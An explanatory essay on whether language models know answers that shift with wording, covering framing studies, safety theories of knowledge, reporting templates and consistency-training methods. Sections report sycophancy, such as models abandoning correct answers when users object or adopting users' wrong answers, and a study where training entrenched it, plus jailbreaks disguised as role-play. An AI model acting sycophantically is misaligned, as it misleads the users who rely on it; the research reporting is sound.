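Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of models with people in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They changed opinion-poll questions in five ways that earlier research had found to affect people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options. They also made three kinds of spelling change that don't affect people's answers, such as swapping letters within words. None of the nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, showed the human pattern for all five changes, and misspellings affected all nine. However, the human patterns came from earlier studies, not from people answering the same questions, and these models are now very old.

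Studdiford and Lupyan gave the same everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one story from a follow-up set, some coffee is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. People had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, and they gave the intended answer, "colder", 79% of the time. When the story mentioned stew instead of coffee, less than 1% of them did.

People and models did worse on similar kinds of problem. Across the categories in the main test, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of a small model, Gemma 4 12B. People gave the intended answer 71% of the time on average, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1.

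The stew result is so lopsided that many people may have understood the story differently, perhaps assuming that Ali was about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. The questions about coffee and stew are also different, so an error on one counts against an answer to the other only if safety is defined to cover similar questions.

A second group of 70 people later retried the problems they had got wrong, with the wording unchanged. The odds of getting a problem wrong the second time were about 3.8 times as high if they had got it wrong the first time, and accuracy on the two attempts had a correlation of 0.60. So lapses of attention don't explain all the errors, but people did change some of their answers even with the same wording.

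Chandramouli and Gernand compared six models with 198 students on choices like the disease problem. The safe option always saved a third of what was at risk, and the risky one saved everything or nothing. Seven cards gave extra information about each choice. Students could open up to four of them before choosing. The models could also read up to four, depending on the limit set for that run. The table shows how often each chose the safe option with little or no extra information.

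| | Described as a gain | Described as a loss | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |
| Students who opened no cards or one | 69% | 49% | 19 |

The students always saw the gain scenarios first, and those scenarios were about different topics from the loss scenarios, so Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the sizes of the students' and models' gaps. The results therefore don't show that models are more easily swayed than people. Tversky and Kahneman's students had a gap of 50 points, which is in the middle of the models' range.

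With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose to 66. Most of the information on the cards counted against the risky option, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a model became less sensitive to wording.

All six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand report that *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that conversational models responded to the framing but reasoning models did not. Framing effects may be harder to avoid when models give advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) stated the same probability as a gain or a loss in requests for high-stakes advice. The framing affected all seven models tested, and answers differed more between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

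### The parity argument

These results suggest an argument for treating people and models alike:

1. People often change their answers when the wording of a question changes.
2. People still know many things, including some that they would get wrong under another wording.
3. The standard for knowledge should be the same for people and models.
4. So a model can know something even if it gets it wrong under another wording.

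Studdiford and Lupyan make a similar argument about reasoning. Irrelevant details change people's answers too, so if critics are right that a model whose answers change this way isn't really reasoning, then people don't really reason either.

The classic experiments support the first premise but not the second. The second requires cases in which someone knows a fact and still gets it wrong, but Loftus and Palmer's students never knew how fast the cars were going. The person who mistakes 798 for an odd number is a better example, if we think she knew all along that it was even. A defender of Williamson's version of safety could reply that she knows less than we thought, or that her mistake was a slip that didn't express a belief.

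If we credit a person with knowledge despite one wrong answer under some wording, then one such answer can't be enough to show that a model lacks it. But applying the same standard to people and models also limits how much we can excuse. If a woman said "Lyon" every time someone asked her "Which city is France's capital?", we would doubt that she knew the capital, however she answered other wordings, and we should doubt it equally of a model that does the same.

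### Whether people's errors are easier to predict

One reply to the parity argument is that people's errors are more predictable. A teacher knows which questions her pupils will get wrong, and she would not expect a doubled space to cause an error. Tjuatja and colleagues' results support this reply for the models of 2023. Tjuatja and colleagues also note that wording affects people less when they feel confident, a pattern the researchers did not find in the models.

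The reply is weaker for newer models, though typos still lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in Romanou and colleagues' worst-case tests. Studdiford and Lupyan found that many models make the same mistakes as people, so a user could predict some of these mistakes by asking what would confuse a person. The most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes. They made fewer errors, but those errors may be harder for a user to predict.

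Whether errors are predictable can affect knowledge as well as convenience. Someone who knows that she misjudges numbers like 798 can recheck the last digit before answering, which is a safer method. A user can do something similar for a model only if she knows which wordings cause errors.

### Whether people correct themselves

People can also notice that two questions are equivalent and correct themselves. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 150 people read two choices about money before making either. Of these, 73% chose options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 other people the combined options directly, all of them chose the better one.

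People easily recognise the better choice once someone has done the addition for them, but few did it themselves. Studdiford and Lupyan also say that people can reflect on their answers and see their mistakes, yet some of their participants defended their wrong answers.

Current models can do much of this too. A model that sees both wordings in one conversation can compare them, and reasoning seems to protect against some framing effects. Faghih and colleagues got mixed results when they asked models to paraphrase the question themselves, since some models gave many more wrong answers.

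People have one clear advantage over models because they remember their earlier answers. A woman who said "Paris" this morning will probably recall it when asked again in different words this afternoon, whereas a model normally starts each conversation afresh. Memory also makes a fair comparison difficult. In a dataset that *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses, each of 81 people answered five questions on a single topic, including paraphrases, and could easily have repeated an earlier answer just to be consistent. Testers can avoid this by giving each wording to different people, as Rugg did, but then they see only the change in the average and miss individual flips that cancel out.

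### Whether it matters that models have millions of users

A person's blind spot affects the few people who ask her, and they can ask someone else, who probably has different blind spots. If a model gives a false answer to a common wording, it may give the same answer to everyone who uses that wording. Rephrasing the question may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity of 42 models' answers to open-ended requests, which averaged 0.82 when the same prompt was repeated and 0.78 when it was paraphrased. A second model isn't always an independent check either, because Studdiford and Lupyan found that even odd-looking mistakes recurred across different models.

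This reply still holds for current models and matters more as their use grows. But people copy mistakes too, through textbooks and rumours, and random sampling means that a model's users don't all get the same error. More importantly, as with the dropped marbles, the number of other users doesn't change this user's own risk. The reply is a good reason for a company to demand more stability from a model than we expect of one person, but it doesn't justify a higher standard for knowledge.

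## Judging an answer that is usually correct but fragile

Suppose a tester asks five models for the capital of Australia, and all five correctly answer "Canberra". She then tries twenty wordings of the question on each model. Whenever a model gets it wrong, it says "Sydney". The results are:

- **20 of 20:** right under every wording.
- **19 of 20:** wrong only when the user mentions an upcoming trip to Sydney.
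- **12 of 20:** wrong under eight wordings that have nothing obvious in common.
- **English only:** right under all twenty wordings in English, but only ten of twenty in Welsh.
- **Until challenged:** right under all twenty wordings, but switches to "Sydney" when the user replies "No, it isn't."

Even if the models use greedy decoding, so that random sampling explains none of the errors, and every wording asks the same question, it is unclear which of these models know that Canberra is the capital.

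### Denying that the model knows

The best reason to deny knowledge is that knowing something shouldn't depend on luck. The answer "Canberra" from the 12-of-20 model is unsafe in the globalised sense, because the user could easily have worded her question differently and got "Sydney". In the same way, the woman with the stopped clock could easily have looked at another time and been wrong.

Williamson and Pritchard disagree about the 19-of-20 model. On Williamson's view, if the wording about the trip is a close possibility at all, the model doesn't know the answer. Pritchard also considers how close that possibility is. Someone packing for Sydney could very easily have mentioned her trip, so on Pritchard's view the model doesn't know either. A pupil doing geography homework could less easily have used that wording, so Pritchard could allow that the model knows. Williamson could agree only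 if he judged the wording too remote to count.

Pritchard's version is also imprecise about how many nearby worlds must contain a true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it in one place as requiring a true belief in "most" nearby worlds and in another as requiring one in "nearly all" the less close ones. If none of the eight failures were in very close worlds, the 12-of-20 model would pass under "most" but fail under "nearly all", which is a good reason to prefer the stricter reading.

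Anyone who denies that a model with 19 of 20 correct answers knows the answer should also hesitate to say that a model with 20 of 20 knows it. A model that fails on 5% of the wordings its users might type is about as likely to get all 20 right in a random sample as to get exactly 19 right. The two models may be equally fragile, and the tester may not have tried the second model on the wording that the first one gets wrong.

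### Saying that it knows to some degree

On Williamson's version, the 19-of-20 and 12-of-20 models may both simply fail, although the first is much more stable. One might instead say that the first knows the capital better. Safety does come in degrees, since one of three safe paths can be the safest.

Most philosophers treat knowledge as all or nothing. Hetherington (2005) describes this view in *Knowing (How It Is) That P*: once a true belief has enough justification to be knowledge, further justification improves the believer's position but not the knowledge itself. *Knowledge Comes in Degrees* (2024) argues against this view on the grounds that justification is part of knowledge and people can be better or worse justified. But a whole needn't come in degrees just because one of its parts does. For example, a student either passes an exam or doesn't, even though passing depends on a mark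 that comes in degrees.

Hetherington rejects the orthodox view for a different reason. He argues that knowing that you have two hands means knowing, more or less fully, how it is that you have them, and a surgeon knows this more fully than most of us. A model might likewise know better that Canberra is the capital if it also knew why Australia chose it. But Hetherington thinks that anyone with even a little of this knowledge simply knows. His degrees measure how much else someone knows about the matter, so they don't support saying that the 12-of-20 model partly knows.

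Ordinary language gives mixed evidence on whether knowledge comes in degrees. The philosopher Jason Stanley argued that it sounds wrong to say that one person knows that Obama is president "better than" another does. In *Graded Propositional Knowledge*, 60 people rated how acceptable such sentences were as English, from 0 to 10. Two sentences about easy facts like this one averaged about 5, while three about harder facts, such as that the speed of light is constant, averaged about 7. Stanley's sentence may therefore sound wrong partly because of the example he chose, though acceptable English doesn't show that knowledge comes in degrees.

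There is also more than one scale to choose from. The English-only model got 30 of its 40 answers right, so it beats the 12-of-20 model overall but does worse in Welsh. Dies and colleagues measure something else in their work on graded stability. For a statement P that a model believes, they take every other statement x that it doesn't reject and calculate:

γ(P) = number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t / number of x

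Here Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, estimated with a probe, and t is the lowest probability among the statements that the model believes. If P's probability stays above t given 176 of 200 other statements, P's stability is 0.88. Across twelve models, the typical stability was 0.88 for statements about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

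These scores don't measure how much a model knows. When Dies and colleagues estimated the probabilities another way, the scores moved much closer to 1. They also warn that a mistaken belief would be highly stable if it survived all counterevidence. To decide whether to rely on an answer with a score of 0.88, a nurse also needs a cut-off, which depends on what could go wrong.

### Letting the standard depend on the speaker

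Imagine a quiz team and an atlas publisher both use the 19-of-20 model. The team says the model knows the capital of Australia, but the publisher, who is about to print 50,000 copies, says it doesn't. Contextualists hold that both can be right, because "knows" works somewhat like "tall" or "flat", which we apply more strictly in some conversations than in others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* (2007), the standard on this view depends on the person making the claim, and typically on how much she has at stake or which errors she has in mind.

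In Stewart Cohen's best-known example, Smith looks at his itinerary at an airport and says he knows that his flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, overhear him. They worry about a misprint or a late change, agree that Smith doesn't know, and go to ask the airline. His claim and theirs both seem reasonable, although Smith's evidence is the same throughout.

Contextualists can easily build this into safety by letting the speaker's concerns determine which cases count as close. The wording about the trip would then count as close for the publisher, but might not for the quiz team. The earlier contrast between the traveller and the pupil was different, because their own situations made different wordings likely, no matter who was describing them.

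The opposing view, invariantism, is that the standard stays the same whoever is speaking. Sosa, Pritchard and Williamson are invariantists, even though safety comes in degrees. Invariantists can explain the airport case in several ways. Mary and John may deny that Smith knows because they are no longer sure themselves, or because saying "he knows" would suggest that they needn't check. Thinking about misprints may also make them seem more likely than they are.

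Critics of contextualism also point out that people don't treat "know" like "flat". If you say that Kansas is flat and a friend points to a small hill, you can explain that you meant it has no mountains, and the disagreement disappears. Telling the quiz team and the publisher that they mean different things by "knows" would probably not satisfy either of them. Contextualists reply that speakers can fail to notice how their own words work, but contextualists still have to explain why people resist the idea that "know" changes meaning even after hearing it.

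On David Lewis's version of contextualism, people can't properly ignore a possible error once they attend to it. If the same is true of wordings, a tester who mentions the trip to Sydney makes it false, in that conversation, to say that the model knows the capital. Michael Blome-Tillmann's version avoids this odd result, because speakers can still properly ignore a possibility that conflicts with what they take for granted.

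Some invariantists let the standard depend on the practical interests of the subject, here the model. This works badly because a language model has no obvious stake in which city is the capital, so it would always face the lowest standard, even when answering the publisher.

David Henderson's version of contextualism is more helpful. It starts from the idea that we say people "know" in order to pick out good sources of information. If a source serves one project, that project can set the standard. But if it serves a community with many purposes, it should be able to rule out every error that matters to any of those purposes, including the ones with high stakes. A general-purpose assistant would then have to meet a high standard, though no higher than the standard for a person who writes an encyclopedia.

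If a tester reports only that a model "knows" the capital, a reader with stricter standards for knowledge may take her to mean more than she does.

### Limiting the claim to a domain

An appealing compromise is to say that the English-only model knows the capital when asked in English. This is more precise than denying that it knows the capital at all, and an English speaker can act on it. In Welsh, the model does no better than a coin toss between Canberra and Sydney.

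*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on seven kinds of change, including paraphrases, irrelevant context and conflicting instructions, at increasing levels of severity. The stronger models coped well with surface changes that kept the meaning, and the severity at which a model collapsed depended on the kind of change, which a single overall score would hide.

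But a tester can define a domain, like a method, so narrowly that any correct answer passes. For example, they could say that the model, which answered correctly for 12 of 20 wordings, knows the capital when asked in one of those 12.

She can guard against this by checking a proposed limit on new wordings. Suppose all eight failing prompts contain the word "city". She writes ten new wordings without it and ten with it. If the word made no difference and the model had a 60% chance of being right on each wording, it would have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten without "city" right. If the model gets those ten right and fails on most of the ten with "city", the limit is probably real. Users can also follow it, because they can see whether they have typed "city".

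### Crediting it with something less than knowledge

One could also say that the 12-of-20 model has a true belief, or useful information, but not knowledge. This recognises that the model does better than a random guess among Australian cities, without ignoring its mistakes. Sartwell would object because he equates knowledge with true belief, but the version of his view that Fierro and colleagues apply to models would not count this model as knowing, because it contradicts itself.

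The tester may also find a weaker claim that the model does know. In an example of Williamson's, someone looks at a tree and believes it is a certain number of inches tall. Even if she is right, she doesn't know it, because her eyesight isn't that precise. But she may well know that the tree is taller than a house. Canberra and Sydney are both in the south-east of Australia, so all twenty of the model's answers correctly place the capital in the south-east. The tester should ask about the region directly, since a model whose answers imply the right region may still name the wrong one when asked.

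The term "useful information" is vague unless the tester explains what it is useful for. For instance, the model's answers could narrow the search for a capital to two cities, but a single answer couldn't establish which one is the capital.

### The five models compared

Safety is only a necessary condition for knowledge, so passing it shows at most that a model may know.

| Result | Williamson | Pritchard | Contextualist | Narrower claim to check |
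|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | May know, if no other close wording fails | May know, if other failures are few and not very close | "Knows" is true in most conversations | It makes few errors on wordings like these |
| 19 of 20 | Doesn't know, if the trip wording is close | May know, if that wording isn't very close | True for the quiz team, false for the publisher | It knows when nobody mentions Sydney |
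| 12 of 20 | Doesn't know, if any failing wording is close | Doesn't know, on the stricter reading | False in nearly all conversations | It knows the capital is in the south-east |
| English only | May know in English, if Welsh counts as another method or isn't close | The same | True when only English matters | It knows when asked in English |
| Until challenged | May know at first | May know at first | True unless the speaker is concerned with users who argue | It knows until someone objects |

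The tester would need more information before judging any of these models. For the 20-of-20 model, she needs wordings from real users. For the 19-of-20 model, she needs to know how often people mention a trip, and whether any mention of Sydney has the same effect. For the English-only model, she needs to know whether its users are bilingual, and whether the model lacks the fact in Welsh or just misreads the question.

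The model that gives in when challenged needs a different kind of test. Its first answers are as good as those of the 20-of-20 model, and the later switch is only weak evidence against them. But once it says "Sydney", it no longer seems to believe that the capital is Canberra, so it doesn't know the capital at that point in the conversation.

Dies and colleagues studied challenges like this by asking models whether a statement was true and then disagreeing three times. They compared pairs of statements that a model had rated as about equally probable. In each of three subjects, ten of the twelve models changed their support for their first answer more, on average, when the statement was the less stable one. The evidence for individual models was weaker, since only 11 of the 36 results had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. The measure included both increases and decreases in support,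 so it doesn't show how often models switched answers.

Resisting a challenge isn't always good, because a model should change a wrong answer. The tester should therefore object to some of the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If the model abandons both equally often, it is responding to the objection rather than the facts.

### What a user with one answer can do

A user who has just read "Canberra" can't tell whether the answer came from the 20-of-20 model or the 12-of-20 model.

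Whether she should rely on it is a separate question from whether the model knows. If e is the chance that the answer is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong answer and C the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when:

e × L > C

Suppose that checking an answer takes a pound's worth of time and always gives the right answer. If the chance of error is 5% and a wrong answer would cost the quiz team a £5 prize, the expected loss is 25p, so the team shouldn't check. If a wrong answer would cost the publisher £20,000 in reprinting, the expected loss is £1,000. Even with a 0.1% chance of error it would be £20, so the publisher should check the answer whether or not the model knows it.

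The user can't determine e from the answer, but she can estimate it roughly from published tests of similar questions. She can also ask again in different words, in a new conversation so that the model doesn't see its first answer. If the 12-of-20 model answered correctly and she picks another of the twenty wordings at random, there is a 42% chance (8 in 19) that it will answer "Sydney" and alert her. For the 19-of-20 model, the chance is 5%. Agreement between the two answers is less informative, because if the 12-of-20 model was wrong the first time, it has a 37% chance of being wrong again.

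Whether the user knows the answer is a further question. If she would have believed "Sydney" just as readily, she was lucky to end up with a true belief. A user who would have doubted "Sydney" and looked it up is in a better position, even with the same model.

### Reporting the result

A useful report gives readers enough detail to apply their own standard. The template below uses the 19-of-20 model as an example and assumes the tester ran a follow-up test.

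| Part | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The original wording, the correct answer and how the tester confirmed it | "What is the capital of Australia?" Canberra, according to the Australian government |
| Method | The model version, instructions, reasoning, tools and decoding | Model X, version 2; no added instructions, reasoning or web search; greedy decoding; a new conversation each time |
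| Variations | How many there were, of what kinds, who wrote them and when the tester chose them | Twenty English wordings chosen before testing: fourteen from users, three with typos and three with irrelevant remarks |
| Failures | The number and type of errors, the prompts that caused them and any follow-up tests | One wrong answer, "Sydney", when the user mentioned a trip there; the same error on seven of ten new prompts that mentioned Sydney; no refusals |
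| Scope | The users and situations that the result covers, and what the tester left out | English speakers asking a single question; no tests in other languages or with users who object |

A tester who also wants to say that the model knows the answer should state which standard she is using and which users the claim covers. She could write, "On Pritchard's version of safety, Model X may know the capital of Australia when a pupil doing homework asks, but not when someone planning a trip to Sydney asks."

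## Training models to answer consistently

If a model answers "Canberra" to most wordings of a question and "Sydney" to the rest, its developer can try to train it to answer consistently. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and build a system that rewords each question several times before replying. Both approaches can make answers more consistent, but a model can still give the same wrong answer to every wording.

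### Training on paraphrases with the correct answer

The simplest method is to show the model several wordings of each question during training, all with the same correct answer. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared ways of doing this in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Shuffling the wordings of all the questions together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four, but it didn't reliably make the answers to individual questions more stable.

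One reason may be that training on different wordings pushes the weights in different directions. Sadrieh found that for 57% of the weights, at least two wordings produced opposite changes, and that averaging the changes cancelled about a fifth of their size. Keeping only the changes that matched the majority direction for each weight roughly halved the variation between wordings in the two smallest models. The advantage disappeared in the two larger models, which Sadrieh trained with a method that needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights.

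In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to check their own consistency. The model had to restate each question, write a paraphrase, and confirm that it would choose the same option for the paraphrase. Choi then measured how much a model's accuracy on each question varied across three wordings. The last column below gives the average standard deviation, calculated from Choi's published scores; a lower figure means steadier answers.

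| Model and subject | Accuracy: before → after | Variation in points: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

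Llama improved most, but Choi had built the test from questions on which the untrained Llama was fully correct under some wordings and not others. Even a change unrelated to paraphrasing would probably have made Llama look steadier on those questions. The smaller gains for Mistral and Qwen are better evidence. Llama's answers to maths questions also became steadier but less accurate.

### Penalising disagreement

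A developer can also penalise the model directly when its answers differ. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, did this with MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. The model strongly favoured yes when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" about one chest X-ray, but slightly favoured no when asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray.

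Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Sadanandan and Behzadan used this one:

L = ½[D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)] + λ[−ln p(y) − ln q(y)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" under the original and the reworded question, and y is the correct answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

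D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

The sum covers every possible answer a. D is zero only when p and q are identical, so the first half of the loss penalises disagreement. The second half falls as the model gives more probability to the correct answer. Its weight is λ, which Sadanandan and Behzadan set to 1.

After this training, the share of questions on which rewording changed the answer fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, which is within the noise for 158 questions. On X-rays from another dataset, the share fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%.

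### Copying the answer to a neutral prompt

Some methods don't need the correct answer. In 2024, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Ask the model a question neutrally and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a hint to the question, such as the user's opinion that the answer is B.
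3. Train the model to give the saved response to the question with the hint.

They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo this way and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it towards that answer. For hints like those in training, the excess fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Training on neutral prompts alone reduced it only to 16. Across eight other kinds of bias, the average excess fell from 43 points to 27. However, when the model judged which of two texts was better, swapping their order still changed its choice 49% of the time, compared with 51% before training.

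Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested the method on newer models at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They also tried a version that makes the model's internal activations, rather than its words, match those for the neutral prompt. To measure sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), they suggested a wrong answer to each question and counted how often the model avoided it.

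| Model | Before training | After matching words | After matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a hint changed by at most 2.5 points. But a model can avoid the suggested answer by choosing a different wrong one, so these figures don't show how often it was right.

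Saved answers have a drawback, according to Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*: the model tends to memorise the surface form of its training examples. In their method, the model writes a new answer to the leading prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the neutral prompt, then scores each token yₜ of that answer:

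δₜ = ln P_model(yₜ | leading prompt, earlier tokens) − ln P_copy(yₜ | neutral prompt, earlier tokens)

If δₜ is large, the hint has probably made the token more likely, and training pushes the model away from it. Three models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after training on saved answers and 8.1% after training with the new method. In one case, training on saved answers also lowered a model's score on a set of maths problems by 28 points. The new method largely avoided such losses.

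### Rephrasing the question at answer time

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the model's input. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, had a model write several paraphrases of each question, collected an answer to each one and used the most common answer. This raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on six benchmarks by an average of 1.8 points over a single attempt (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 2.7). It also did better on five of the six than voting over repeated samples of one wording.

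More disagreement between the answers didn't mean a bigger gain in accuracy. Adding typos made the answers disagree on 37.8% of questions, compared with 27.4% for paraphrases, but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that paraphrases work better because they keep the meaning, so the vote is between plausible answers. The procedure costs two to six times as much as a single answer.

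The system can also average the probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" 55% and "Canberra" 45% under each of two wordings, and "Canberra" 99% under a third. "Sydney" wins the vote by two to one, but "Canberra" has the higher average, at 63%. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that averaging did consistently better than voting.

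Higher accuracy doesn't show that the combined answer is stable. To find out, a tester has to reword the user's question and run the whole procedure again for each wording.

### Stable falsehoods

Suppose a developer calculates Sadanandan and Behzadan's loss for three versions of a model that must choose between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia.

| Probability of "Canberra" under two wordings | Penalty for disagreement | Penalty for inaccuracy | Total |
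|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The penalty for disagreement is the same for the first version, which is right both times, and the third, which is wrong both times. It is higher for the second version than for the third, although the second favours "Canberra" under both wordings.

When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained their model with the disagreement penalty alone, it learned to answer "Yes" to every question about every X-ray. A model can also be consistently wrong without giving every question the same answer. Sadrieh picked six questions on which a model's answers had varied widely. For four of them, a model trained to be steadier gave the same answer under every wording, and one of those four answers was wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that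 models with very consistent answers often had low accuracy.

Including the correct answer in the loss prevents this on the training questions, but someone has to supply it. Methods that copy the model's answer to a neutral prompt rely on that answer being good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. Africa and Mani first trained models to confirm users' arithmetic, which led the models to confirm wrong answers too, and then applied consistency training. Matching words raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 points on average, but results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Matching activations raised it by 19 points, and only 2 of the 20 runs reduced it. Africa and Mani explain that the models' answers to neutral prompts often contained the fault already, so the training reinforced it.

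Training a model to give the same answer under every wording can also remove a useful warning. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under 8 of 20 wordings and wrongly answers "Sydney" under the other 12. A user who tries two of those wordings at random has about a 51% chance of getting two different answers, which would give her a reason to check. If the developer trains the model to agree with its own most common answer, she will get "Sydney" both times.

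### Stability limited to familiar wordings

A model may become stable only under the kinds of rewording used in its training. Sadrieh tested a penalty much like Sadanandan and Behzadan's on unseen examples. In the two Llama models, it produced the closest agreement of any method when the tasks and wordings were familiar, but lost this advantage when they were new.

Training a model to ignore hints can fail when the hint moves to a different part of the prompt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, used four methods to train two small models to ignore hints, always putting the hint before the question. All four made the models follow hints in that position less. But when the hint came at the very end of the prompt, the two methods that match a model's internal workings removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect.

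A user could write "I think it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" or just as easily put the same remark last. Both are nearby cases, so a model that resists the hint only when it comes first can still give an unsafe answer, in the globalised sense. Gupta and colleagues also tried one of the methods with hints in all four positions during training. This extended the protection to the end of the prompt, but in one of the models it halved the protection at the beginning.

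Testers should keep some kinds of rewording out of training. If a developer trains a model on confusing paraphrases like those from *Hallucination-R1*, more paraphrases from the same generator are a weak test of that model.

### Ignoring differences that matter

Training can also teach a model to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues used their methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, so that the model will answer it. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond as it would to the undisguised request reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless requests resembling jailbreaks that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Other training settings had milder effects on both, so a developer has some control over the trade-off.

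Gupta and colleagues similarly found that training made a model discount hints whether or not they were correct. They took questions that the model had got wrong without a hint and added a hint naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. After training, the correct hints had lost about as much influence as the wrong ones.

This matters less for knowledge than it might seem. A hint like "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason for the answer, so a model that is right only because it followed the hint is right by luck. The greater danger is that a model that learns to ignore such hints will also ignore users who give good reasons. Gupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that efforts to suppress sycophancy can have this effect.

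Small differences in wording can also reverse the right answer. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" share most of their words, but if the X-ray clearly shows one, the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no. A training set that mistakenly treats these questions as paraphrases could teach the model to give both the same answer.

### A paired test

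To detect these failures, a tester can pair each set of paraphrases with questions that look similar but have different answers. For the capital of Australia, she might use these:

| Prompt | Correct answer | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Original question |
| Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra | Yes |
| I'm packing for Sydney. What's the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Yes |
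| What is the capital of Austria? | Vienna | No |
| Which city was the seat of Australia's government in 1920? | Melbourne | No |

"Austria" differs from "Australia" by only two letters, so a model that has learned to ignore typos might answer "Canberra" to both. The remark about packing adds several words without changing the question. Including both kinds of edit stops a model from passing by reacting to how much of the text changed.

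The tester then runs the test as follows:

1. She has people confirm the correct answer to every version before she tests the model.
2. She includes some kinds of rewording that the developer did not use in training.
3. She marks each answer right or wrong, because a model that changes from "Canberra" to "Salzburg" when asked about Austria has noticed the difference and still got the answer wrong.
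4. She passes the model on a question only if it answers the original, all the paraphrases and all the altered versions correctly.

Here is how one imaginary model might do on 100 such sets before and after two kinds of training:

| | Original and all paraphrases right | All altered versions right | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 80 | 62 |
| After training on paraphrases alone | 90 | 40 | 38 |
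| After training on paraphrases and altered versions | 88 | 85 | 80 |

An ordinary paraphrase test would rank the model in the second row highest, even though it has lost half of its ability to detect when the question changes.

Faghih and colleagues credit Ribeiro and colleagues with formalising tests in which a change of wording should leave the answer alone. A study of robots comes close to the full pair. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) scores robot-control models on paraphrased instructions and also on wrong ones, and calculates:

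language share = (success with the correct instruction − success with a wrong one) / success with the correct instruction

If a robot completes a task 80% of the time with the correct instruction and 76% of the time with a wrong one, its language share is only 5%. It would handle paraphrases well because it hardly uses the instruction.

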